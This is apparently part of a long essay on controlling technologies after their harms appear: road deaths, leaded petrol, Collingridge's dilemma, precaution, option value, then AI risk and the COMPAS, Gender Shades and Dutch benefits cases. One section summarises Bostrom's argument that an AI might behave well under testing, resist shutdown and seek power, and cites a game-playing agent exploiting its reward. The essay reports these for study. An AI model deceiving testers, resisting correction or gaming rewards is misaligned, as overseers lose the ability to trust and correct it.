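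| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 20,771 | 122 | 16.98 | 18 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.50 | 26 |
| 1972 (highest total) | 55,600 | 1,260 | 4.41 | 26 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 3,324 | 1.10 | 11 |

The rate per mile fell by 80% between 1966 and 2025, but the number of deaths fell by only 28%. The reason is arithmetic:

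*deaths = deaths per mile × miles driven*

Each mile became about five times safer, but Americans drove 3.6 times as many miles, which cancelled most of the gain. In the 1920s, driving grew so much that annual deaths rose from about 12,000 in 1920 to almost 30,000 in 1929, even though deaths per 100 million miles fell from 25.5 to 15.0.

Deaths per mile measure how dangerous a given journey is, while deaths per person measure the danger created by the whole system of cars, roads and long commutes. In the United States, road deaths per person rose between 1925 and 1966 even though deaths per mile fell. The figures since 1976 leave out people who died more than 30 days after a crash, so the recorded improvement is slightly too large.

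It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from regulation. The death rate per mile fell by an average of 2.7% a year both from 1925 to 1966 and from 1966 to 2025. Better roads, better hospitals and more experienced drivers would probably have saved many lives without the federal standards. But the earlier decline had stalled, and the rate rose between 1961 and 1966. It then fell by more than 4% a year until 1992, which one would expect if the new rules became more effective as older cars left the road.

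According to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, federal safety standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. The agency's statisticians use crash records to estimate the effect of each safety feature, then calculate how many more people would have died without it. An earlier agency review, *Lives Saved by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (Kahane, 2004), covered other safety technologies as well as the standards. The effects of the two are hard to separate because manufacturers might have fitted some features anyway. The agency is also judging its own rules. The exact total is therefore uncertain, but the benefit was plainly large.

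Progress has been uneven since. Deaths per mile rose sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic, then fell from 2022, and in 2025 were about the same as in 2010. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimated that 16,750 people died in the first half of the year, a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles.

### Leaded petrol

Cars also caused harm that was slower and harder to see than crashes, and governments left it uncontrolled for decades after scientists had identified it.

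General Motors and its partners began promoting tetraethyl lead in the early 1920s as a petrol additive that made engines run better. Lead was already a known poison, and in 1924 five workers died after exposure at a New Jersey plant that made the additive. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a warning that the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson gave in April 1925. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed.

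The US Public Health Service held a hearing that May. A committee of experts then examined garage workers and drivers for several months and found no good grounds for a ban, though it called for further study as use grew. The industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades. By the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained lead, as Henderson had feared.

In February 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed the first federal limits on lead in petrol based on health. Its officials argued that the Clean Air Act let them take prudent measures without irrefutable proof of harm. They relied on signs that lead interfered with the production of haem, a component of blood, and treated this interference as an early stage of damage to the nervous system. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* describes how hard it was to find scientists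 who would support the proposal in public, because few published studies backed it and it contradicted the prevailing view. After fifty years of widespread use, there was still not enough independent research to settle the matter.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973. Besides harming health, leaded petrol damaged the catalytic converters that manufacturers began fitting to reduce smog, so drivers of newer cars had to buy unleaded. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Poorer countries took longer. In 2002, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and its partners began a campaign to end its use, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it, in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

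The control lag was about 48 years from Henderson's warning to the first American limits, and 96 years to the end of sale worldwide. UNEP cites an estimate that the ban prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, and studies suggesting that lead lowered exposed children's IQ by 5 to 10 points. The death estimate deserves some caution because it comes from a model and UNEP cites it while celebrating its own campaign. If it is roughly right, leaded petrol killed about as many people a year as road crashes now do worldwide.

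The 2022 review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* presents leaded gasoline as a warning against ignoring early evidence of harm and spreading chemicals without testing them properly. The case also seriously weakens the use of cars as an example of harms being successfully controlled after they are identified. An expert identified the danger of leaded gasoline almost at once. But no victim could trace a heart attack or a lower test score to a particular filling station, the companies selling the additive dominated the research, and the harm had reached every continent before governments acted.

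Carbon dioxide is a second case, and governments have not yet brought it under control. Scientific advisers warned President Johnson in 1965 that burning fossil fuels could change the climate. The first federal limits on greenhouse gases from new American cars applied to 2012 models, 47 years later. UNEP attributed nearly a quarter of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions to transport in 2021 and expected the share to reach a third by 2050. As with deaths per mile, total emissions can rise even when emissions per mile fall, because people can drive more. Carbon dioxide also accumulates in the atmosphere, so cleaner cars do not undo the warming that earlier ones caused.

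### Calabresi's gift

Whether the history of the car counts as a success also depends on what a life is worth. In a 1985 passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010), Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a federal judge, describes a question he used to ask first-year law students. He asked whether they would accept a gift from an evil deity that would make everyone's life more pleasant, in return for the lives of a thousand young people chosen at random each year. Almost all the students refused. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the car, which by his figure was killing about 55,000 Americans a year.

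One of his former students objected in *Covid-19, the Evil Genius, and How to Think about Societal Risks* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that the story casts the listener as a central planner who condemns people to death. In a country of 300 million, 50,000 deaths a year give each person a yearly risk of about 1 in 6,000. Many people might accept that risk for the convenience of a car, especially since they could reduce it by driving sober and slowly. The story also rules out the possibility that cars save lives, which they do, for instance, by getting patients to hospital.

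This is a good reply for drivers but a weaker one for people outside the car, who bear the risk without choosing it. Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, reports that 7,080 of the 39,254 Americans killed on the roads in 2024 were pedestrians. Careful driving also could not protect anyone from breathing the lead that petrol put into the air.

In *Pricelessness and Life* (2005), Keating accepts Calabresi's point that every society trades some lives for other goods, but disputes how it should do so. A cost-benefit test puts a price on lives and justifies a precaution only if it costs less than the harm it prevents, so a small convenience for enough people could outweigh a few deaths. Keating argues that fairness demands more where the risk of death is significant. In his view, those who create the risk should reduce it as far as is feasible, and people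 should face serious danger only for something comparably valuable.

On Keating's view, someone could accept the car and still condemn how governments managed it. Getting to work or reaching a hospital may justify some risk, but a more stylish dashboard or slightly cheaper petrol does not. A cost-benefit test could support the same verdict, because seat belts cost little compared with the injuries they prevented. The better comparison for policy is between the car people got and the car they could have had if governments had required known remedies sooner. Calabresi's students instead compared a world with the gift to a world without it.

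By that standard, governments made driving far less dangerous without giving up the car, but they took decades to do it, and more than four million Americans have died on the roads since 1900. They could take that long because each crash killed only a few people. Even in 1972, the worst year for road deaths, no crash threatened the country's ability to count the dead, study the causes and change the rules.

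## When control after the fact works: the theory from 1980 onward

By 1973, when American officials first limited lead in petrol, oil refiners and carmakers had relied on it for half a century. The British scholar David Collingridge thought such delays were normal. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary of this problem: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the harms are plain, companies, jobs and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

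Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma. Lawyers write about a related "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Faster legislatures would ease the pacing problem but not remove the Collingridge dilemma, because they would still have to decide before they knew what the harms were.

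Some technologies have been controlled, which would be impossible if the dilemma were literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why control succeeds in some cases and not others by separating two requirements. Governments need to know what causes a risk and what would reduce it, and they need the legal authority, technical skill and political support to act.

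Sometimes the knowledge exists from the start, as when a new kind of factory burns a familiar fuel and chemists already know what the smoke will do. In other cases, strong control makes up for weak knowledge. Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest example of his dilemma, because nobody could reliably calculate the risk of a major accident. But there were few reactors, technically competent organisations ran them, and almost everyone agreed that accidents had to be prevented, so engineers built in several layers of protection. The article puts the eventual deaths from Chernobyl, the worst accident, at about 4,000, against 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power stations in 2010 alone. A few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters, but the record is much better than people expected in the 1970s.

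The hardest cases have involved newly discovered ways of causing harm. Refrigerant gases called CFCs were already widely used when chemists found in the 1970s that the gases destroyed the ozone layer. Governments have also struggled with technologies whose effects depend on how people use them, such as smartphones, and with loosely defined fields in which one name covers many different risks. The article puts artificial intelligence in that last group.

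### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge had little faith that forecasting could solve the dilemma, but he did not consider the dilemma hopeless. He advised governments to expect mistakes and to choose technologies they could correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that researchers often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work.

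He used several tests of whether a decision was correctable. One was its *control cost*, the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be wrong. Another was how sensitive the result is to error. A decision passes this test if people can discover and fix a mistake quickly, and if the mistake leaves them little worse off than the right choice would have. He was wary of projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle.

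Suppose a city needs more electricity and can build either one large power station or ten small ones, one after another. The large station would probably produce cheaper power. But if the third small station turned out to have a serious design fault, the city could still change the other seven. Collingridge would accept the higher price of power to keep that choice.

He also described how institutions lose the ability to notice their mistakes. Energy planners who fear shortages build enough capacity for a generous forecast of demand. The plentiful supply encourages people to use more, which seems to prove the forecast right. Competing companies may all refine the same design and stop looking at alternatives. Experts can contribute to the problem too. Genus and Stirling give the example of the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken threshold for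 safe exposure. Collingridge wanted continuing public criticism of experts, including on technologies already in wide use.

His most demanding advice was to avoid any decision that cannot be taken in small steps. A government choosing power stations can follow that advice, but it is much harder to apply to a consumer product, since no authority ever decided that Americans should drive 900 billion miles a year. Genus and Stirling add that he never explained how to determine who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain real influence over it.

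Later writers have been more willing to forecast. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of the dilemma. One is to keep regulation flexible, which is close to Collingridge's answer. The other is to predict early which futures a technology might lead to, including how people would react to different rules.

### Precaution and permission

Governments still need a default when nobody knows how harmful a technology is. Under the *precautionary principle*, they may act against a serious threat before scientists have proved it. The standard wording is in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". In 1998, a group of environmentalists, scientists and officials meeting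 at Wingspread, Wisconsin, went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

The best argument for precaution is that it works like insurance. People buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire, and a small chance of disaster can justify a moderate expense. Demanding proof of harm before acting also favours those who profit from delay, as the makers of leaded petrol did. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) cites a 1980 case in which a federal appeals court upheld air-quality standards for lead without requiring a medical consensus that the effects were clearly harmful.

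Sunstein, an American legal scholar, nevertheless rejects the strong form of the principle, arguing that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. A government that blocks a nuclear power station as a precaution may burn more coal instead. He thinks people find the principle helpful only because they focus on one danger and overlook the others. This objection is serious for the Wingspread version but much weaker against the Rio version, which covers only serious threats and cost-effective measures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes a similar point about replacing fossil fuels, where officials first have to work out which choice is the cautious one.

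Supporters of *permissionless innovation* start from the opposite default. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) argues that governments should generally allow a new technology unless whoever wants to restrict it makes a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. He argues that any problems that develop "can be addressed later".

Thierer's best argument is that people learn what a technology is good for, and how to live with it, by trying it and making mistakes. A government that plans for every worst case therefore also prevents the best cases, and nobody can identify the people who would have benefited from a product that was never sold. One of his examples is 23andMe, a genetic testing company that American regulators ordered in 2013 to stop marketing health information with its $99 kit.

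Thierer accepts precaution where a rigorous cost-benefit analysis supports it. But that analysis requires an estimate of the harm, which Collingridge said nobody has when a technology is new. Thierer also wants clear evidence of actual harm before governments restrict a technology. Leaded petrol would probably have met that standard only after decades of use. His default of leaving new technologies unrestricted works best when a later remedy is still possible.

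The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), Thierer conceded that the precautionary principle is not always as rigid as its critics claim. Todt and Lujan (2014), who defend precaution, accept that it can hold back particular technologies but dispute that it hinders innovation in general. The OECD recommends asking whether to allow a technology, and also how and under what conditions people should use it.

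### The value of waiting

Economists had already worked out when it is better to wait for more information. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can justify restricting an activity. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, explains their example of a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to loggers. If they preserve the forest, they can still allow logging later, but they cannot undo logging once it has happened. Preservation therefore has an extra benefit, called *option value*, of keeping both choices open until more information arrives.

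Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restated the result in a model with two periods. Logging at once brings a known gain, *B*, in the first period. In the second period, having logged the forest brings either a further gain, *G*, with probability *p*, or a loss, *K*, with probability 1 − *p*. The authorities will know which it is before the second period begins. The expected values are:

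*log now = B + pG − (1 − p)K*

*wait and learn = pG*

The loss does not appear in the second line because authorities who have waited will log only if it would bring a gain. Logging now is therefore better only if *B* is greater than (1 − *p*)*K*. The size of the possible later gain makes no difference, because the authorities can get it either way.

Suppose *B* is $10 million, *G* is $60 million, *K* is $40 million and the odds are even. Logging now is worth $20 million on average and waiting is worth $30 million. An official who forgot that better information was coming would leave out the $20 million option value, value waiting at only $10 million and send in the loggers. If *B* were $25 million, logging now would be the better choice despite being irreversible.

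Applying this to regulation is harder, because rules can be irreversible too. Sunstein points out that a company cannot recover what it spent on equipment to comply with a rule that later proves unnecessary. Option value can therefore be a reason to delay the rule instead of the technology, depending on which mistake would be harder to undo.

The source of the information also matters. Arrow and Fisher assumed that it would arrive whether or not anyone logged the forest. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that if people can learn only by going ahead, the case for some development is stronger. An oil company, for example, may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off California. But biologists can study a forest's plants without felling the trees, and Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental questions were more like the forest case.

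Much of the disagreement between Thierer and his opponents is over this factual question. Delaying a technology's release yields very little information if its effects appear only in wide use, but there is less reason to release it before studying it if laboratory research can reveal them. A small trial may also provide most of the information, in which case the best policy would be to start small, much as Collingridge advised.

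### Six conditions for control after identification

Together, these theories and the record of past risks imply six conditions under which a government can safely let a technology spread and deal with its harms later.

1. *Early harms are small and visible.* People can then learn from the first accidents at a tolerable cost. Electric shocks and car crashes killed a few people at a time in plain view, but lead from petrol did its damage unseen.
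2. *People can trace the harm to a cause.* Otherwise nobody knows what to change. An inspector could find the bare wire that had killed someone, while carmakers could for decades blame drivers for deaths that safer interiors would have prevented.
3. *Society can recover from the harm.* Every death is final for the person who dies, so the test is whether the survivors can still learn and respond. They could after every electrical accident and car crash, but some of the carbon dioxide from cars will stay in the atmosphere for centuries.
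4. *Exposure grows slowly relative to the control lag.* A late rule does more good if use has doubled once than if it has doubled ten times. Electricity took decades to reach most American homes, which gave insurers time to write fire rules, but American driving grew more than sevenfold between 1925 and 1966 while car design went largely unregulated.
5. *The thing controlled does not evade detection.* Inspectors have to be able to find it and test it honestly. Wires and cars cannot hide, although power companies hushed up accidents and Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests.
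6. *Someone has the power and the will to act.* New York had a law and a board in place before the deaths of 1889, while Congress did not regulate car design until the scandal over General Motors.

Each condition is a matter of degree. Electricity met them better than cars did, and among the harms from cars, crashes met them much better than leaded petrol did. Even the successes depended on some luck. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that letting pollution grow and controlling it later works only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving" and does not suddenly collapse first.

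A technology that fails one of these tests may still be worth having. Civil aviation and nuclear power fail the first, because a single early accident could kill many people. Governments allowed both but relied heavily on rules that applied before any harm occurred.

### How fast growth magnifies delay

The fourth condition is the easiest to express in numbers. Suppose that *E₀* people are exposed to a technology when its harm first becomes recognisable, and that the number doubles every *d* years. Each exposed person suffers harm at a yearly rate *h*, and the control lag is *L* years. Adding up the harm over the whole lag gives:

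*harm before control = h × E₀ × (d / ln 2) × (2^(L/d) − 1)*

Here ln 2 is about 0.693, and *L/d* is the number of times exposure doubles before control arrives. The table gives illustrative results for a technology that starts with one million users and harms one in a thousand of them each year.

| Exposure doubles every | Control lag | People exposed when control arrives | Harms before control |
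|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 6 years | 2 million | 8,700 |
| 6 months | 6 years | 4.1 billion | 2.95 million |
| 6 months | 3 years | 64 million | 45,000 |
| 6 months | 1.85 years | 13 million | 8,700 |

The technology is equally dangerous to each user in every row. With a six-year lag, faster growth alone multiplies the harm by about 340. Under the faster growth, a government would have to bring the harm under control within about 1.85 years to keep the total at 8,700. Making the product half as dangerous would halve the 2.95 million harms, but halving the lag would cut them to 45,000.

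A government can shorten the lag at several points. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper on AI that operates physical machines such as robots, distinguishes the delay before disruption becomes visible from the delay before institutions respond. Good accident records shorten the first delay, and legal powers already in place shorten the second.

### Harm that nobody can undo

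The formula applies to harms that keep happening until someone stops them. A disaster that destroyed a society's ability to respond would happen only once, leaving nothing to control afterwards.

Suppose a technology carries a 1% chance of such a disaster each year. The chance that it happens within six years is 1 − 0.99^6, or about 5.9%, and if it did, nobody could learn from it. Six years without a disaster would be poor evidence that the technology is safe, because that would happen about 94% of the time with a yearly risk of 1% and every time with no risk.

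In the early 1970s some biologists feared that experiments with recombinant DNA, which combine genes from different organisms, might release something catastrophic. Some physicists later raised the possibility that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Experts assessed both risks, the research went ahead and no disaster followed. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this outcome could reflect either good judgement or luck. Airlines can make a stronger case for their safety because they record and study many minor failures, which give some information about how a major one might begin.

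Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes a separate principle for each of these dangers. Under the first, regulators who face an irreversible harm and know little about its size or likelihood would pay for an option to prevent it later. Under the second, they would take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. Neither principle determines how much to spend. If the yearly risk in the example were one in 100,000, the six-year chance would be about 0.006%, and a precaution that was clearly worthwhile at 1% might cost more than it was worth. Experts may be unable to agree on which of those figures is closer to the truth for a disaster that has never happened.

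### What the model leaves out

The harm formula is deliberately crude. It assumes that growth never slows, although 4.1 billion people is already about half the world's population. It also assumes a constant harm rate, but users may become more careful or the product may become more powerful. Finally, it assumes that control ends the harm at once, whereas it took decades for most Americans to start wearing seat belts. Growth can also affect the lag. If a product spreads quickly, people may notice its faults sooner because it harms more of them, but its makers may also become a rich industry that can resist regulation.

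The largest omission is the benefit people would lose if early rules kept them from using the technology. Suppose each year of use is worth $100 to the user. In the slower case with a six-year lag, people get about 8.7 million years of use before control arrives, worth roughly $870 million. In the faster case they get 2.95 billion years, worth $295 billion. A ban at the outset would prevent all the harm during the lag, but also all of that benefit.

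In both cases the ban would cost $100,000 for each harm it prevented, because faster growth increases harms and benefits in the same proportion. That would be worth paying to prevent a death but not a minor inconvenience. Rapid growth alone therefore does not justify a ban, but it makes it much more valuable to find a remedy early that reduces the harm and lets people keep using the product, as seat belts did for cars.

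## Two research communities form, 2014 to 2022

Judging whether AI meets the conditions for control after identification requires evidence about the harm it does. From the mid-2010s, one group of researchers looked for that evidence by reasoning about future systems far more capable than any that existed, while another tested systems that courts, companies and governments were already using.

The groups had little contact. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, found that researchers on the fairness and accountability of present systems rarely, if ever, discussed how those systems could threaten humanity's survival. They trace the academic study of existential risk to a 2002 article by Nick Bostrom. Most writers on existential risk from AI began by assuming a machine at least as capable as a person.

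### Bostrom's argument about future systems

Bostrom brought the argument to a wide audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In outline, it runs as follows.

1. AI systems may eventually surpass people at most intellectual work, including planning and scientific research.
2. A very capable system need not have good goals. It will pursue whatever its design or training gave it, and designers can describe what they want only roughly.
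3. Almost any goal gives such a system a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both make success more likely.
4. The system may therefore behave well while people are testing it and could still correct it, so good test results would be weak evidence of safety.
5. If it later gained more power than people could take back, nobody could undo the mistake.

The system could harm people without hating them. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including the things people need to live.

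In 2014 researchers had little evidence for these steps, but they soon had small examples of unintended goals. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. The fault was obvious to anyone watching, and it hurt nobody. Researchers still had no system on which to test the claims about hidden intentions and irreversible power.

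Critics also questioned whether a single machine would pull ahead of everyone else. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems should fail first, giving people a chance to learn from those failures. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that advanced AI might arrive as many specialised services instead of one agent with its own plans. This is a serious objection to the book's more dramatic scenarios, though many systems can also fail together. By 2021 researchers such as Joseph Carlsmith were arguing that a system could seek power without reaching any particular level of general intelligence.

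Bostrom argued that the problem was worth working on even if disaster was unlikely. If a project cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million, then with eight billion people alive it saves 8,000 lives on average, before counting future generations. The argument's weak point is that the one-in-a-million figure can only be a guess. The philosopher Toby Ord's widely quoted estimate of a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century is also a personal judgement.

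### COMPAS and the meaning of a fair score

Researchers who studied existing systems could count their errors. The most famous case concerned COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. It uses 137 questions, none about race. Broward County, Florida, adopted it in 2008 to help judges decide whom to release before trial.

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested there in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. It treated any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. The table gives the results for 6,150 black and white defendants, calculated from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

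| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Among those not arrested again, share labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Among those arrested again, share labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Among those labelled higher risk, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the middle two rows that the program was biased against black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, rejected this. Its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant, argued that the analysis had ignored the different rates of reoffending in the first row. It defended the score by arguing that a given label should mean the same thing for everyone, and the last row shows that it roughly did.

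Both sides were describing the same data, and simple arithmetic shows why they could not both be satisfied. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 400 of 1,000 in another. A program flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, including 200 who do not reoffend, which is 40% of the 500 people in that group who do not reoffend. In the second group it flags 400 people, including 160 who do not reoffend, which is 27% of the 600 who do not. A flag is equally accurate in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are wrongly flagged more often in the first.

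Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version for scores that express probabilities. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *y* the average score of those who do and *x* the average score of those who don't. If the scores are accurate for the group as a whole, the average score must equal *p*:

*p = p × y + (1 − p) × x*

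Rearranging gives:

*x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)*

Fairness in ProPublica's sense requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. That makes the left-hand side the same, so *p* must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. A human judge who estimated these probabilities would face the same limit.

The proof changed the argument from whether COMPAS was fair to which kind of fairness a court should want. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) observes that improving an algorithm on one measure can leave officials with a hard choice about another. But the proof does not justify a gap as large as Broward's. More accurate predictions would allow a smaller one, and ProPublica found that COMPAS ranked a random pair of defendants correctly only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

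The data also had faults. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample. This inflated the first and last rows of the table but not the error rates in the middle, which were the basis for the charge of bias. A more serious problem is that the data counted arrests, which are not the same as crimes. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, some of the difference in the first row reflects policing.

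COMPAS had been in use in Broward for eight years before anyone published these error rates. Researchers at Florida State University had examined it there in 2010 and found it equally accurate across races, but they did not check whether it made different kinds of mistakes for different races. New York began a pilot of COMPAS in 2001 and published its first full evaluation in 2012, without looking at race. The harm was hard to see from any single case, because a defendant wrongly labelled dangerous could not know how often the program mislabelled other people.

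Some individual effects did become known. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* describes Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. A judge who saw his high score rejected a plea deal for a year in jail and gave him two years in prison. After the program's creator testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, the judge cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without the score.

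In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected an appeal by Eric Loomis, whose judge had cited his score when sentencing him to eight and a half years. Loomis had argued that he could not challenge a formula that Northpointe kept secret. The court let judges keep using the scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required a written warning that the formula was secret, that no Wisconsin study had validated the tool, that there were doubts about whether it was racially biased, and that it needed to be kept up to date.

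Evaluating COMPAS only by its errors leaves out what judges did before they had it. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, compared more than 10,000 Broward court records from before and after the program's introduction. It found that judges confined fewer people of both races afterwards, but the racial gap grew. County officials had told ProPublica that they did not use the scores in sentencing, so something else may explain part of the change. If the finding is right, withdrawing COMPAS would have narrowed the gap, but judges would have confined more people.

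### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that labels faces in photographs as male or female. They suspected that published accuracy figures were misleading because light-skinned faces made up 80% of one standard test collection and 86% of another. They built a more balanced collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type.

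They then ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates as high as 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The portraits were posed in steady light, so poor photographs could not explain the difference.

Nobody knows how much damage the products had done by then. Wrongly guessing someone's sex usually does little harm. The bigger worry was that the police were using related technology to identify suspects. Researchers had warned about this in 2012, when a study found that face recognition systems of the kind American police used were less accurate for women, black people and young adults. That was six years before *Gender Shades*, which made companies act by naming them.

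IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two companies took about 190 days. By August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points, depending on the product. This control lag was far shorter than those for electricity and cars. But the pressure worked mainly on the companies in the study. Amazon's product, which the study had not covered, still misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women that month.

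Face recognition has since become much more accurate. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best systems now miss the right person in well under 1% of searches that use good photographs. But police have continued to make wrongful arrests after false matches. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a black man, for a theft he had not committed, after software matched his driving licence photograph to a blurred security image. By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight such arrests in the United States, and most of the people arrested were black.

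Better software alone does not prevent these arrests. A search of millions of photographs will usually return somebody who resembles the suspect, even if the suspect is not in the database. The police then have to check the match, and in several cases they skipped obvious steps such as looking into an alibi. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a face recognition match alone.

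### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The most damaging of the three cases happened in the Netherlands, where the tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and reclaims it from those who did not qualify. From the mid-2000s it applied the rules so strictly that a parent who had missed a signature or failed to pay a small part of the childcare cost could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros.

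In 2013, during a political panic about benefit fraud, the authority began using a machine-learning model to choose which claims to check. The model gave each application a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model could use whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as a factor. Officials could see the score, but neither they nor the parents could see the reasons for it. Many families fell deeply into debt, and some lost their homes.

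Parents complained for years, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019. The National Ombudsman exposed part of the problem in August 2017, in a report on more than 200 families who had lost their benefits because they used the same childminding agency. Journalists and two members of parliament then uncovered much more. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

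The harsh repayments had run for about 12 years before an official body condemned even part of the practice. The tax authority had used the model for four years by then, and for seven by the time a regulator established how the model used nationality. The remedies were far larger than those for COMPAS or *Gender Shades*. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, and the government promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 such parents.

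The model caused only part of this. The severe repayments began long before it, and a model without bias would still have sent families, though different ones, into the same ruinous process. Automation added a way of selecting targets that nobody affected could see or contest. People who cite the scandal as a pure failure of AI therefore overstate their case, but it was not an ordinary failure of administration either.

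### Attempts to bring the groups together

By the late 2010s some researchers thought the division was doing harm. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that it was a mistake, because work on making today's systems reliable and their decisions understandable could also help with more powerful ones, and because the institutions governments set up for current problems would shape how governments handled later ones.

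Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, took up that call and asked how people who disagreed so deeply could work together. They feared that politicians would treat a quarrelling field as a set of rival interest groups. They contrasted the nanotechnology researchers of the early 2000s, whose public feud reduced their field to a caricature, with the scientists whose united opposition to missile defences helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These few selected cases make it plausible that open feuding wastes a field's influence, though they can't prove that unity produces good policy.

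Their solution was an idea from constitutional law, the *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people settle on a practical measure without agreeing on why it is right. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did this when they agreed on a list of rights despite their incompatible philosophies.

One of their examples is a restriction on AI tools that let governments or companies secretly steer what people believe and do. Someone concerned with present harms could support it to protect privacy and limit the power of technology companies. Someone concerned with existential risk could support it without being persuaded by those reasons, for fear that a regime might use such tools to fix its own values in place forever.

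Stix and Maas acknowledged three drawbacks. Such an agreement may collapse when AI changes, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It may end a debate too early, so that both sides settle for a worse policy than further discussion would have produced. It may also be only a vague principle, such as a promise to develop AI responsibly, which hides the disagreement and gives no practical guidance.

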